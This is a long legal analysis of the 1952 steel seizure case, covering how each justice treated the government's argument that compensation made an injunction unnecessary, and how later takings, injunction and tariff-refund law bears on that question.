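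He could also have cited the steel seizure as a precedent. In its petition, the government used earlier seizures this way, listing twelve that Franklin Roosevelt made before Congress passed a wartime seizure law in 1943. It suggested that judges had said little about the President's power because they were reluctant to enter such a delicate field. It also cited *Pewee*, the coal case about compensation, as indirect support for the power, although both sides in that case had agreed not to contest the seizure's legality. An owner who accepts compensation without challenging a seizure's legality may therefore weaken the next owner's case. Pine rejected this use of history, reasoning that repeating an unchallenged illegal act does not make it legal.

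The courts still did not have to decide the constitutional question at the first opportunity. The Supreme Court's order of 3 May froze wages without addressing presidential power, and for a month it protected the companies from the change they most feared. Leaving the question undecided does an owner limited harm if a court can prevent the irreversible part of a seizure and a final hearing follows soon. But Sawyer's lawyers had opposed the wage freeze in all three courts, and Pine noted in a footnote that they had also opposed an early hearing on the merits.

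## How the justices answered the remedial arguments

The U.S. Supreme Court published seven opinions on 2 June 1952, and very little of them is about remedies. Justice Black, who wrote for the Court, dealt with the government's remedial arguments in nine sentences. Justice Frankfurter gave them about a page. The three dissenters, who thought the seizure lawful, did not defend those arguments.

Justices Frankfurter, Douglas, Jackson and Burton joined Black's opinion, so his nine sentences had five votes. Justice Clark agreed only with the result.

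### Black's nine sentences

Black began Part I of his opinion by restating the government's argument that the district court could have refused the injunction without reaching the Constitution, because the seizure had not harmed the companies irreparably and they had adequate legal remedies. The government had also argued that an injunction would hurt the country more than the seizure hurt the companies. Black did not list this among the government's reasons for refusing an injunction, and he never answered it.

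Black then called the two arguments he had listed "closely related, if not identical", since both rested largely on the claim that the Court of Claims would fully compensate the companies even for an unlawful seizure. This is mostly right, because a loss that a court will fully compensate is not irreparable. But the government had also argued that the companies' fears about their management were guesswork and that some wage increase was coming anyway. Neither point depended on the Court of Claims, and Black avoided discussing these points by merging the two arguments.

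On compensation, Justice Black said only that earlier cases had "cast doubt" on the companies' right to recover for an unlawful taking. He cited *Hooe* and *North American* for that doubt, and *Larson* as pointing the other way. He did not say that the Court of Claims would reject the companies' claims. He also did not discuss the government's promise not to object to that court's jurisdiction, its reading of the Tucker Act, or *Hurley v. Kincaid*, the flood-control case on which its most careful argument relied.

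Black was much firmer about the harm. He wrote that seizing and operating going businesses was "bound to result" in present and future damages that would be difficult or impossible to measure. That difficulty would support an injunction even if the Court of Claims had been certain to hear the companies. But he cited no evidence of it, although U.S. Steel's negotiator had sworn in detail that an imposed wage increase would weaken the company in its next bargain with the union. Black came closest to that point in Part II, where he recalled that Congress had refused in 1947 to let Presidents seize plants to stop strikes, apparently because seizure would interfere with collective bargaining. He used this history to show that Truman lacked the power to seize the mills, and did not connect it to the injunction.

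In his last three sentences, Black said that the district court, "viewing the case this way", had seen no reason to delay a constitutional decision. He agreed, found the question *ripe* (ready for a court to decide) on the existing record, and said the Court would decide it. Black had taken the remedies first, as the government had asked, and he generously credited Judge Pine with having done the same, although Pine had ruled on the Constitution before considering money remedies.

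The Court therefore held that a judge could decide the constitutional question at the preliminary injunction stage, and it affirmed the injunction. Its reasoning relied in part on the difficulty of measuring the damages. Black's opinion did not decide whether an owner can collect compensation for an unauthorized taking, so *Youngstown* does not establish that the Court of Claims cannot award it.

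Part II nevertheless made the companies' chances of payment look worse. The government had argued that Congress authorized the taking of steel mills in the Defense Production Act and that Truman had merely skipped the prescribed procedure. Black found no statute that expressly authorized the seizure or from which the power could fairly be implied. *Hooe* required almost exactly that authority before an owner could collect. Black also said that he did not understand the government to rely on a statute for the seizure. He ignored that it had relied on one to show that the companies would be paid, though not to defend Truman's power.

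He could not have used this conclusion in Part I without making his argument circular, a problem the government's own argument had. He avoided this by relying only on doubt about payment. That was enough because the government was offering the Court of Claims as a substitute for an injunction, and the substitute was inadequate if the companies might not be paid there.

### Frankfurter on the judge's power to enjoin

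Frankfurter thought Pine had started "at the wrong end". He wrote that the first inquiry must be into a district judge's power to issue a temporary injunction, not the powers of the President. He considered it a basic duty of the Court to avoid a constitutional issue whenever it could honestly decide the case on another ground, especially when the issue set two branches against each other.

This was the government's own position, and Frankfurter held it sincerely. He was the justice most likely to accept the remedial arguments. He had voted in May to let the court of appeals hear the case first. The Volokh Conspiracy's *From Justice Frankfurter in the Steel Seizure Case (1952)* (2026), a blog post by a law professor, also notes that his philosophy often led him to take a more minimalist view of constitutional restraints in other cases.

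Frankfurter rejected the argument about money in one sentence. The Steelworkers had filed a brief showing that the seizure had consequences nobody could translate "into dollars and cents", and he reasoned that the same considerations applied to the companies. The brief was useful support because the union had no interest in exaggerating the companies' injuries, but Frankfurter did not say which consequences he meant or explain why a harm to the workers should also be a harm to their employers. The link is probably the bargaining between them, since both sides lose the chance to trade one demand against another if the government sets the terms.

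Frankfurter had better evidence in an appendix to his opinion, though he did not mention it in his discussion of the injunction. He listed earlier federal seizures of plants, mines and railroads, with the changes in employment terms that officials made during each. Many of the entries from the Second World War record a wage increase or a rule requiring workers to keep up their union membership. According to a note to the table, management kept these changes after it got its property back, unless otherwise indicated. This supports the companies' claim that they could not expect to reverse a wage increase once Sawyer left.

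He then took up the argument that Black had omitted. He accepted the government's rule that a court should refuse an injunction to a plaintiff otherwise entitled to one if a "commanding public interest" outweighs the plaintiff's right. He also distanced himself from Pine's remark that a strike would do less harm than judicial timidity, calling it an unnecessary "large epigrammatic generalization."

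He objected to the effect the rule would have if courts applied it to emergency powers. A President who claims such a power will nearly always say that a great public interest requires it. If the damage from interrupting the President were enough to stop a court from asking whether he had the power, courts could almost never ask. A President who claimed a greater emergency would be safer from review, whether or not the Constitution gave him the power.

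Frankfurter's answer to the government's argument about the war effort is the best that any justice gave, but it has a gap. He treated refusing an injunction as refusing to inquire into the seizure's legality, and a court can inquire without enjoining. It could declare a seizure unlawful but leave the official in possession for a while to give Congress time to act. The gap may not have mattered much in the steel case, since the government believed that a ruling against the seizure would free the workers to strike. But in an emergency where the harm comes only from returning the property, a judge could accept everything Frankfurter said about inquiry and still delay the order.

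The word "always" also needs qualification. The Court had weighed the harms in the government's favor for a month, when it left Sawyer in possession of the mills but barred him from changing wages. Frankfurter supported that order. His argument is therefore about using the public interest to end a lawsuit, as the government wanted, and it leaves room for using it to decide who holds the property during the suit.

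### Douglas on who can pay

Douglas had little to say about injunctions, but he did the most damage to the government's argument about compensation. He reasoned in four steps:

1. When the United States takes over a plant to settle a labor dispute, it takes property in the constitutional sense, even if it stays only a week.
2. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay for what it takes.
3. Only Congress can raise the money, because the Constitution gives the President no power to raise revenue.
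4. The branch that can pay for a seizure is therefore the only one that can authorize it, or make it lawful afterwards.

The government had argued that the companies did not need an injunction because the United States would have to pay them. Douglas reasoned that this duty to pay made the seizure unlawful. By that reasoning, whenever the government's lawyers assured the courts that the Treasury would be liable, they were also saying that Truman had committed money that only Congress could provide. The companies had raised the cost to the Treasury mainly as a reason not to guarantee compensation, while Douglas treated it as a limit on presidential power.

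Frankfurter's account of past legislation gives some support to Douglas's view that the decisions to seize and to pay belong together. Congress had authorized seizures of production, transport, communications or storage facilities at least 16 times since 1916, and Frankfurter found that it had usually legislated in detail about compensation.

Douglas left unclear what the government owed the companies for the 55 days it held the mills. In his main text he wrote that the United States "must pay compensation for the temporary possession", without adding that the possession had to be lawful. In a footnote he quoted the rule in *North American* that the government is liable only for authorized takings. He probably meant that payment is a condition of a lawful seizure, and that an owner whose property the President takes without authority needs a court to return it. But he did not say so, and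 a company that read only the main text might have expected to be paid.

His argument is also harder to square with cases in which owners had collected without a specific statute, two of which he dealt with in the same footnote. In *United States v. Causby*, the case about low military flights for which he had written the Court's opinion, he said that Congress had authorized the flights even though it had not thought of them as taking anyone's land. This saves his theory but loosens it, since Congress need only have authorized the activity that caused the loss, even if it never decided to take the property or pay for it. The government could then have replied that Congress had authorized an enormous defense program, which Truman was trying to keep supplied with steel. Chief Justice Vinson made nearly the same argument in dissent. The answer would have to be that Congress told the military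 to fly aircraft but never told anyone to run steel companies. That distinction is sensible, but it comes from reading the statutes rather than from asking who controls the money.

*United States v. Russell*, in which the Army had taken private steamboats during the Civil War, was more awkward for Douglas. The Court had upheld compensation on the ground of military necessity. Douglas put wartime seizures connected with military operations "in a different category" but did not explain why. An Army quartermaster cannot raise revenue any more than a President can, so the reasoning about money doesn't justify treating their seizures differently. There may be other reasons to do so, such as the lack of time to ask Congress when an army is in the field.

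An older case that Vinson cited, *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), fits Douglas's reasoning better. An Army officer had seized a trader's wagon train during the Mexican War. The Court found no emergency that justified the seizure and upheld a judgment against the officer personally. He had acted without authority, and the public paid only because Congress later chose to pass an act covering the judgment. That arrangement protects the Treasury, but it would have been a poor substitute for an injunction in 1952, because the owners' compensation would have depended on the Secretary of Commerce's personal wealth or on Congress's willingness to pay.

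Douglas cited *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* to show that a temporary seizure is a taking for which the United States must pay, but it is also the most difficult case for his position. According to Frankfurter's table, the President cited no specific statute for the seizure in that case, which took place in May 1943. If only Congress could make such a seizure lawful, and the government is liable only for authorized takings, it is hard to see why the mine's owner was compensated.

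Douglas could have replied that both sides in *Pewee* had agreed not to dispute the seizure's legality, so the Court did not have to consider who had authorized it. He also accepted that Congress could ratify a seizure afterward, and Congress passed a wartime seizure law in June 1943, while the government still held the mines. But according to Vinson, the bill's sponsors opposed an amendment that would have expressly validated the coal seizure, because they thought it would cast doubt on a power the President already had, and the amendment failed. Congress may have approved of the seizure, but it did not think it was giving the President authority he had lacked. *Pewee* shows that courts will sometimes order payment without considering who authorized a seizure, but not how they would rule if the government raised the question.

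### Jackson, Burton and Clark

Jackson wrote the concurrence that lawyers now cite most often, but he did not analyze the companies' remedies. Near the end he listed things that nobody could know if the Court approved the seizure, including what "rights to compensation would be claimed or recognized" and what event would end the seizure. The government had treated payment as settled, but Jackson considered it uncertain because the government had acted without a statute that would tell owners their rights.

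He also said that the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act were part of a body of legislation inconsistent with the seizure. That makes it hard to base a compensation claim on either act, as the government had proposed.

In May, Burton had wanted to wait for the court of appeals. By June he thought the validity of Truman's order was "ripe for decision", and he concluded that the injunction should stand because Truman had intruded on Congress's powers. He did not discuss harm. In *Pewee* he had dissented because the mine's owner had not proved that the seizure cost it anything. His vote for Black's opinion is consistent with that position, since an owner may be unable to prove a loss in the Court of Claims if it is hard to measure.

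Clark did not discuss remedies either. He declined to join Black's opinion because he disagreed with its narrow view of presidential power in emergencies, so his refusal is no sign that he disagreed with Part I. His reading of the Selective Service Act does, however, bear on the balance of harms. The Act let the President seize a plant whose owner "refuses or fails" to fill a defense order, and Clark stressed that earlier versions had covered only a refusal. Bethlehem's lawyer had argued that a company shut by a strike was not guilty of refusing an order, but the 1948 wording did not require the company to be at fault.

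Clark complained that the government had never explained why it could not have placed orders and then used this power. To show that it could have acted quickly, he cited a Pennsylvania factory that the government seized in 1918 on the same day it served a compulsory order. If he was right, enjoining Truman's seizure did not require choosing between upholding the Constitution and supplying ammunition, because the government might have kept at least some defense steel coming under a statute.

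### What the dissenters assumed

Vinson, writing for himself and Justices Reed and Minton, conceded nearly every remedial argument in one sentence. He assumed that the courts could restrain Sawyer and that the companies were "entitled to equitable relief" if Truman's order was unconstitutional. He did not ask whether the companies could be compensated with money instead. He also did not suggest that the Court should have avoided the constitutional question, although he complained that Pine had decided it without hearing evidence.

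Chief Justice Vinson relied heavily on the officials' affidavits about steel and the war to show that Truman had the power to act. The government's remedial argument had used them to show the harm of stopping the seizure, which Vinson had no need to weigh once he had concluded that the seizure was lawful.

Compensation came up only in Vinson's discussion of whether the Fifth Amendment forbade the seizure. He wrote that it did not, because the companies were assured of payment "if the taking is not otherwise unlawful". This condition meant that payment was not assured for an unlawful seizure, which was the case that mattered for the injunction. The government's lawyers had conceded this to Pine in April and spent much of their Supreme Court brief trying to escape the concession. No justice adopted their claim that the Court of Claims would pay for an unlawful seizure. Even for a lawful seizure,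 Vinson's assurance was not very generous, since he cited *Pewee*, where he had joined the dissent that would have awarded the owner nothing.

### Whether nine sentences were enough

Some lawyers thought the Court could have decided the case on the remedial arguments alone. William Rehnquist, Jackson's law clerk in 1952 and later Chief Justice, wrote that the result was a surprise partly because there were good reasons, "amply supported by precedent", for not reaching the constitutional question (quoted in Adler 2002, *The Steel Seizure Case and Inherent Presidential Power*). In 1952, the Harvard law professor Paul Freund discussed how the Court could have slowed the litigation.

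Devins and Fisher, in *The Steel Seizure Case*, cite Freund to support their view that judges might have sidestepped the dispute if it had arisen in late 1950 or early 1951, when the country still backed the war. By the spring of 1952 the war was at a stalemate and Truman was very unpopular. His lawyer had also told Pine that the courts could not review whether an emergency existed. Devins and Fisher note that the press embraced Pine's ruling, and Rehnquist came to believe that public opinion considerably influenced the justices.

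The political mood may explain why the justices were so willing to decide the constitutional question, but it does not show that their answer on remedies was wrong. It does make Black's brevity more of a problem. If the mood partly led the Court to depart from its usual caution, the Court's stated reasons needed to be good enough to persuade someone who did not share that mood.

In *The Steel Case*, Schubert (1953) accused the Court of "judicial irresponsibility" and thought its seven opinions were worth considerably less together than separately. He also complained that the justices who joined Black said they agreed with him but gave little other sign of it in their own opinions. He was criticizing the ruling on presidential power, and there the complaint has real force. On remedies the justices were more united than he suggests, since nobody contradicted Part I and even the dissenters assumed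 that an injunction was the right response to an unlawful seizure.

A stronger criticism is that the Court could have left its order of 3 May in place and sent the case back for a trial. That order barred Sawyer from changing wages without the companies' consent, so it had already removed the harm they feared most. At trial, Pine would have had to make findings about harm, and the government could have tested the companies' affidavits by cross-examination. In *Mayo*, the Florida grapefruit case, the Court had scolded a trial judge for deciding a constitutional question too early and failing to make such findings. Black did not mention *Mayo*, and he made no findings of his own.

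But that alternative would not have vindicated the government, which had asked the justices to dismiss the suits and leave the companies to seek compensation. The 3 May order protected the companies only by restraining Sawyer, and a court would have had little reason to restrain him if money could repair the harm he did. A trial would also have kept the workers on their old wages for months. Both sides were asking for a quick ruling, and the legal question did not depend on how much the companies had lost.

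Black could decide the case without settling whether the Court of Claims could pay for unauthorized takings, and he also had a good reason to leave that question open. If he had said that it never could, he might have denied compensation to owners who discovered too late that an official had no authority, while saying that it always could would have given the next President an argument against an injunction.

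Black's silence about the war effort is harder to excuse. The government had affidavits from eight officials on that subject, and five appeals judges had relied on the danger to national security when they stayed Pine's injunctions. Black could have adopted Frankfurter's answer in a sentence or two. Because he did not, the majority affirmed an injunction in wartime without explaining why the harm to the public was not a reason to withhold it. The only explanation is in Frankfurter's opinion, which no other justice joined.

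## Payment instead of injunctions in the law since 1952

Justice Black said only that earlier cases "cast doubt" on whether an owner could collect compensation for an unlawful taking, and the Supreme Court has never settled the point. The court of appeals that reviews compensation claims has since moved somewhat closer to the government's 1952 position. Congress has made it easier to ask for an injunction against a federal official, although the Supreme Court has made it harder to get one.

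### Owners whose property Congress let officials take

The Supreme Court dealt first with officials who did have authority. In *Malone v. Bowdoin* (1962), people who claimed to own land in Georgia sued to eject a Forest Service officer who was occupying it for the government. They did not allege that he had exceeded his powers, so the Court treated their suit as one against the United States, which had not consented to be sued.

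The Supreme Court's *Dugan v. Rank* followed in 1963. People with water rights along the San Joaquin River in California had sued in 1947 to stop federal officials from storing and diverting water at a dam. A district judge eventually ordered an injunction unless the government built works to protect their water supply. Congress had given the officials power to acquire water rights, so the Supreme Court told the owners to sue instead under the Tucker Act for the fall in the market value of their land.

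Under these cases, an owner gets money but no injunction if the official had authority. If the official had no authority, the owner can get an injunction but, under *Hooe*, no compensation. Every owner gets some remedy, but a judge must first decide whether the official had authority, a decision the government had wanted to avoid in 1952.

The Supreme Court repeated the *Hooe* rule in the *Regional Rail Reorganization Act Cases* in 1974. Congress had required eight major railroads to transfer their property to a single new company, and the challengers feared that they would not be fully paid. The Court held that the Tucker Act remained available to them. It quoted *Hooe* in a footnote but said the rule did not matter in that case, because Congress had authorized the government's actions.

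### Unlawful takings that count as authorized

The appeals courts then began to distinguish an *unlawful* taking from an *unauthorized* one, as Judge Antonin Scalia did in *Ramirez de Arellano v. Weinberger* (1983). An American rancher in Honduras had sued to stop the U.S. military from using his land for a training camp. Scalia thought the rancher should seek money instead, and called it "extreme" to say that the Tucker Act never applies when officials exceed their statutory or constitutional powers. The full appeals court let the rancher seek an injunction, though the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds.

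The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, adopted a similar distinction in *Del-Rio Drilling Programs v. United States* (1998) and went further in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), relying on a 1944 statute about the spread of disease, had barred landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who did not pay rent. In August 2021 the Supreme Court found it "virtually certain" that the CDC had exceeded its authority, and the eviction ban ended. By then, landlords had asked the Court of Federal Claims for compensation. That court dismissed their case because it considered the taking unauthorized, but the Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one.

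Judge Prost assumed that the CDC had exceeded its statutory authority. She held that its order could still be "authorized" for the purpose of compensation if it passed two tests:

1. The officials acted within the normal scope of their duties, for example by carrying out an act of Congress in good faith.
2. They did not violate an explicit prohibition or some other clearly expressed intention of Congress.

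The CDC passed both tests because preventing the spread of disease between states was its job, and other courts and three Supreme Court justices had found merit in its reading of the statute. Congress had even extended the moratorium for a month.

Prost read *Hooe* narrowly, as a case about an agency that occupied a basement after Congress had refused to pay more rent for the building. Government lawyers had proposed much the same reading in 1952, but in *Darby* the government argued the opposite. After defending the moratorium as lawful for months and losing, it said it owed the landlords nothing because the moratorium had been unauthorized. Prost objected that this theory would allow what the steel companies had feared: officials could occupy property, resist the owner's lawsuits for months, and then refuse to pay "because they had no business being there in the first place."

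Judge Dyk dissented. He argued that an official who exceeds the statute that gives him his power acts without authority, though one who breaks another law or gets the facts wrong may still be acting with authority. He could find no Supreme Court or Federal Circuit decision that had made the government pay when an official exceeded such a statute. He also pointed out that these landlords could have sought an injunction in 2020 but did not.

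Dyk's position fits the precedents better, since the Supreme Court stated the authority rule in general terms many times and Prost had to explain each case by its facts. Prost is more persuasive about fairness, because landlords in another case challenged the moratorium promptly and still needed most of a year to end it.

In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025), the full Federal Circuit refused the government's request to rehear the case, over three recorded dissents. Judge Chen agreed with the refusal but thought both readings of "authorized" were reasonable, and said that only the Supreme Court could provide the clarity needed. In the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), the government said it had not decided whether to appeal. It let the final deadline of 3 November 2025 pass without appealing, according to Poist (2025) in *DOJ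 Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry’s Moratorium Lawsuit Win*, an article for a landlords' association.

The case went back to the Court of Federal Claims. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reports that the case now includes 2,633 claims and that the two sides are discussing a settlement. The landlords once asked for $26 billion, but one of their lawyers expects about $1 billion. They have waited five years or more for the rent, though most of them could calculate the exact amount.

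### Whether the 1952 government would win this point today

The government would have a better chance today than in 1952 of showing that the steel companies could be paid for an unlawful seizure, but it would probably still lose. *Darby* would help it somewhat, because Truman acted openly and his lawyers defended the seizure in three courts. Three justices also agreed with him, the same number that Prost counted in the CDC's favor.

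The main difficulty is that Truman was not trying to carry out any particular statute. The government could borrow Chief Justice Vinson's argument that Truman was preserving a whole defense program that Congress had enacted. But if that argument is enough, a President could pass the first test in nearly any emergency, since Congress has nearly always enacted something the emergency threatens.

The second test is harder still to meet. Black had stressed that Congress refused in 1947 to let Presidents seize plants to stop strikes. In *NBH Land Co. v. United States* (1978), one of the cases that Prost distinguished, the Court of Claims denied compensation over a proposed military base expansion that Congress had twice rejected. The government could reply that Congress had rejected a specific project in that case, whereas in 1947 it had only declined to grant a general power. This distinction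 is fair, but Congress had also set up a different procedure for dangerous strikes, which Truman did not use.

The court in *Darby* did not treat *Youngstown* as settling the question of payment. Prost noted that the Supreme Court had only acknowledged the doubt about payment when deciding whether to reach the constitutional question. But the remedy still falls short of "plain, adequate, and complete," because it depends on a contested test that two of three judges adopted and the Supreme Court has not reviewed.

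The government's most careful 1952 argument was that Congress had authorized the taking of steel mills and Truman had merely skipped the required procedure. *Hurley* remains good law, but the Court of Claims limited it in *Southern California Financial Corp. v. United States* (1980), holding that officials have no implied authority to take property when Congress expects to approve the taking first and they do not seek its approval. The government could still distinguish the steel seizure from that case because the Defense Production Act had required a court filing and a deposit, not a further vote of Congress.

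The government's promise not to object to payment would be worth somewhat more today. In 1952 the government suggested that any requirement that a taking be authorized would limit the Court of Claims' jurisdiction, which no promise could enlarge. The trial court in *Darby* dismissed the landlords' case for failing to state a valid claim, not for lack of jurisdiction. A defendant can decline to raise that kind of defense, although a judge need not accept the defendant's view of the law.

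Two other changes affect who pays. Justice Douglas had argued that only Congress could raise the money for a seizure. Congress has since created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court judgments, and the Supreme Court pointed to it in *Preseault v. ICC* (1990) as a source of compensation for takings. The fund makes payment more certain but Douglas's worry more serious, because an official can now commit the Treasury without Congress voting on the particular payment. The Westfall Act of 1988 generally protects federal employees from personal liability for torts committed on the job. A company could no longer sue Sawyer for damages even in theory, so an owner who fails the *Darby* tests may be unable to get money from anyone.

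Even a certain right to payment would not answer Black's other reason for the injunction, that the companies' losses would be hard to measure.

### Suing for an injunction after 1976

In 1976 Congress amended the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on challenges to federal agencies. A court may no longer dismiss a suit against a federal agency or officer merely because it is really a suit against the United States, as long as the plaintiff seeks something other than "money damages". The Supreme Court had relied on that ground in *Malone* and *Dugan*. The steel companies had avoided it by arguing that Sawyer had exceeded his powers, and today they would not need that argument just to get into court.

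The waiver has several limits that matter for a seizure:

- It does not apply if another statute that permits suits against the government expressly or impliedly forbids the relief the plaintiff wants. The Tucker Act has this effect on contract claims.
- The Quiet Title Act of 1972 covers disputes over title to land in which the United States claims an interest. It lets the government keep the land even after losing, if it pays. A government that seized a factory might try to bring the case under this act, but Sawyer claimed only temporary control of the mills and did not dispute who owned them.
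- The Administrative Procedure Act excludes military authority exercised in the field in time of war. A steel mill in Ohio is not in the field.
- The President is not an "agency", as the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), so a plaintiff still has to sue the official who carries out the order.
- Courts keep their power to refuse an injunction on ordinary equitable grounds, and the Act's own right of review generally covers agency action only where the plaintiff has no other adequate remedy in court.

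The last limit preserves the government's 1952 argument almost intact, and the Supreme Court has since tightened the ordinary requirements for an injunction. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, it held that proving the defendant broke the law does not automatically entitle a plaintiff to a permanent injunction. The plaintiff must also show that it suffered irreparable injury, that remedies such as damages are inadequate, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that an injunction would not harm the public interest.

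*Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008) did the same for preliminary injunctions. Environmental groups had obtained one restricting the Navy's use of sonar in training because the sonar might harm whales. The Court said that a plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case and that irreparable harm is *likely*, not just possible. Judge Pine's unexplained sentence about irreparable harm would not satisfy *Winter*. The companies' evidence on wages probably would, since Sawyer had announced on television that he would raise them, but their fears about trade secrets and damaged plants probably would not.

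*Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) seems to be the most helpful decision for the government. A Pennsylvania township had ordered landowners to let the public visit graveyards on their land. The Court held that an owner could go straight to federal court when a local government took property without paying. It added that because governments now generally provide a way to get compensation, "equitable relief is generally unavailable" against a taking.

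A government lawyer in a new steel case would quote that sentence early, but *Knick* concerns an owner who complains about not being paid. In *Lingle v. Chevron* (2005), the Court explained that the Fifth Amendment's compensation clause assumes an otherwise proper government action. If the action is improper for another reason, such as the lack of a public use, "no amount of compensation can authorize" it. The steel companies complained that Truman had no power to take their mills, so *Knick* would not decide their case. A company that pleaded only a taking without payment would probably be denied an injunction.

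Under the older cases, an owner who could show that an official had exceeded his statute got an injunction but could not get compensation. *Darby* may entitle that owner to both. When the Supreme Court ended the eviction moratorium in 2021, it said the landlords risked irreparable harm because they had "no guarantee of eventual recovery". The government can now argue that the landlords' victory in *Darby* at the Federal Circuit gives later owners more of a guarantee, which strengthens its case for denying them an injunction.

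### The 2025 grant cases

Two emergency orders in 2025 suggested that district courts might lack jurisdiction over some of these cases. In *Department of Education v. California*, eight states challenged the termination of teacher-training grants, with about $65 million still to be paid. A district judge temporarily ordered the department to restore the grants. On 4 April the Supreme Court stayed his order by five votes to four. The majority thought the order probably enforced "a contractual obligation to pay money", which the 1976 waiver does not cover, and that the states should have sued in the Court of Federal Claims.

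The majority also said that the states had the resources to keep their programs running and could recover the money later if they won. If the states chose to close the programs instead, the majority reasoned, they would be causing the harm themselves. Chief Justice Roberts and the three liberal justices would have left the order in place.

*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, decided on 21 August, involved about $783 million in medical research grants. The Court split five to four on two questions, with Justice Barrett in both majorities. She agreed with four justices that challenges to the grant terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and with the other four that the district court could probably hear the challenge to the guidance behind them. Justice Jackson objected that researchers would have to bring two lawsuits in two courts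 to get complete relief.

These orders have little bearing on property seizures. The states and researchers relied on grant agreements and wanted the government to resume payments, whereas a steel company relies on its ownership of a mill and wants the mill back. In *Bowen v. Massachusetts* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the 1976 waiver can cover even some orders to pay money, because an order giving a plaintiff the very thing it is entitled to is not an award of damages. That reasoning applies more easily to an order to return a factory.

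Two parts of the reasoning could still hurt an owner. If the company already supplied the government under a contract, officials might say they had taken the property under that contract, and a judge might then send the dispute to the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but has no general power to issue injunctions. The majority's point about the states' resources would also apply to most large companies. U.S. Steel, for example, could certainly have afforded to run its mills while it waited for payment.

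Barrett's division also resembles the choice the steel companies faced. An owner could challenge a seizure order in a district court and seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but usually not at the same time. An old statute bars that court from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has another suit pending on substantially the same facts. The owner would normally have to finish the injunction case first and still file the compensation claim within the six-year time limit.

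### A promise to refund the emergency tariffs

In the tariff litigation of 2025 and 2026, the government again told courts that it would pay later. President Trump had imposed tariffs on most imports under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign emergencies. In May 2025 the Court of International Trade, which hears customs cases, held them unlawful and ordered the government to stop collecting them. Government lawyers asked for a stay, saying that importers who had sued would get their money back with interest if the tariffs turned out to be illegal. The Federal Circuit granted the stay but did not say how much the promise had influenced it.

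A second group of importers asked the trade court to halt *liquidation*, the step at which customs officials fix the final duty on a shipment, because they feared they could not get refunds afterward. The government replied that it would not oppose a later order recalculating the plaintiffs' duties. The court refused the injunction on 15 December 2025, as EY's *US Court of International Trade clarifies refund pathway for IEEPA tariffs* describes. It found that it had power to order refunds after liquidation, as Mondaq's *Court of International Trade provides clarity on potential IEEPA tariff refunds* also explains. It added that the government could not win the motion with its promise and then take the opposite position.

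That last rule, *judicial estoppel*, was not part of the argument about the government's promise in the steel case. It would help an owner whose lawyers persuaded the judge to rely expressly on the promise. It would not have fixed the main weakness of the 1952 promise, because estoppel cannot give a court jurisdiction it lacks. The trade court did not have that problem because it had decided for itself that it could order the refunds.

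On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. According to Freeman Law's *IEEPA Tariff Refunds* (2026), the opinion did not mention refunds, although the government had collected about $166 billion. Orrick's *Court of International Trade Orders Refunds for IEEPA Tariffs* (2026) explains that on 4 March the trade court ordered refunds for all importers whose duties were not yet final, whether or not they had sued.

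Tariff refunds began arriving in May. One of the lead challengers, the wine importer V.O.S. Selections, reported a refund of $110,000, according to the Washington Examiner's *US importers ‘impressed’ with Trump tariff refund rollout as reimbursements trickle in*. By 31 July, within six months of losing the case, the government had paid about $100 billion, including interest, and had accepted claims worth $128.68 billion for processing, according to Xinhua's *Trump administration hands back 100 billion USD in tariff refunds* (2026).

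The government has been less accommodating toward importers who did not sue. In August it argued that the trade judge had overstepped by ordering refunds for them (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge's order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). This does not break its promise of refunds, which it made to plaintiffs, but importers who had heard only that refunds would follow might not have known about that limit. Importers whose duties had become final were at particular risk. In *Why Importers Should Assess IEEPA Refund Claims Now*, Finkelstein warned that those who waited for instructions might miss the deadline to sue.

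The tariffs were about the easiest possible case for payment later, because the government had taken money, its own records showed the amount for each shipment, and one court had clear power to order it back. But a refund with interest does not compensate an importer who lost customers by raising prices or closed for lack of cash. The steel companies' main loss, a weakened bargaining position, was also of a kind that a refund does not cover. The tariff refunds are good evidence that the government will return a known sum under a court's supervision, but little evidence of what it would pay for a loss like the steel companies'.

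### Statutes that now allow a seizure

If the government could rely on a seizure statute, it would avoid most of these problems, because the taking would be authorized and *Dugan* and *Knick* would both support compensation over an injunction. Several such statutes still exist. Title 10 in the table is the part of the U.S. Code on the armed forces.

| Statute | What the government may take | When |
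|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act, section 18 | A plant, mine or other facility | After its operator refuses or fails to fill a compulsory order for military or atomic energy supplies |
| Title 10, industrial mobilization | A plant that makes, or could readily make, arms or military supplies | In war or when war is imminent, after a refusal to fill a compulsory order |
| Title 10, condemnation | Land, including its temporary use, for munitions plants and some other military purposes | After officials file a condemnation case |
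| Title 10, transportation | All or part of a transportation system | In wartime |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Radio stations and wire communication facilities | In war or under a threat of war, and for radio in some other emergencies |

Section 18 is the closest fit for a steel mill, and it has changed little since Justice Clark said Truman should have used it. The President can use it in peacetime, but must first decide that national security requires prompt delivery, and then place an order for goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. After a seizure, the government may run the plant to produce those goods and must pay fair compensation. But section 18 would not let the government run a whole industry for civilian customers.

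The industrial mobilization law descends from the section of the 1916 National Defense Act that Justice Holmes relied on in *International Paper*. It is narrower, because it requires war or imminent war and applies only to an owner or manager who refuses an order.

The Defense Production Act no longer helps the government much, because its power to requisition and condemn property, on which the government based its most careful argument about payment, lapsed in 1953. Title I still lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities and make companies accept and prioritize defense orders, but Congress grants that power for only a few years at a time. A President might claim that allocating a facility includes taking it over, but Congress put the power to take property in a separate title and let it expire, which is strong evidence against that reading.

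The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest and confiscate some foreign property during armed hostilities, but it contains no general power to seize an American company's plant.

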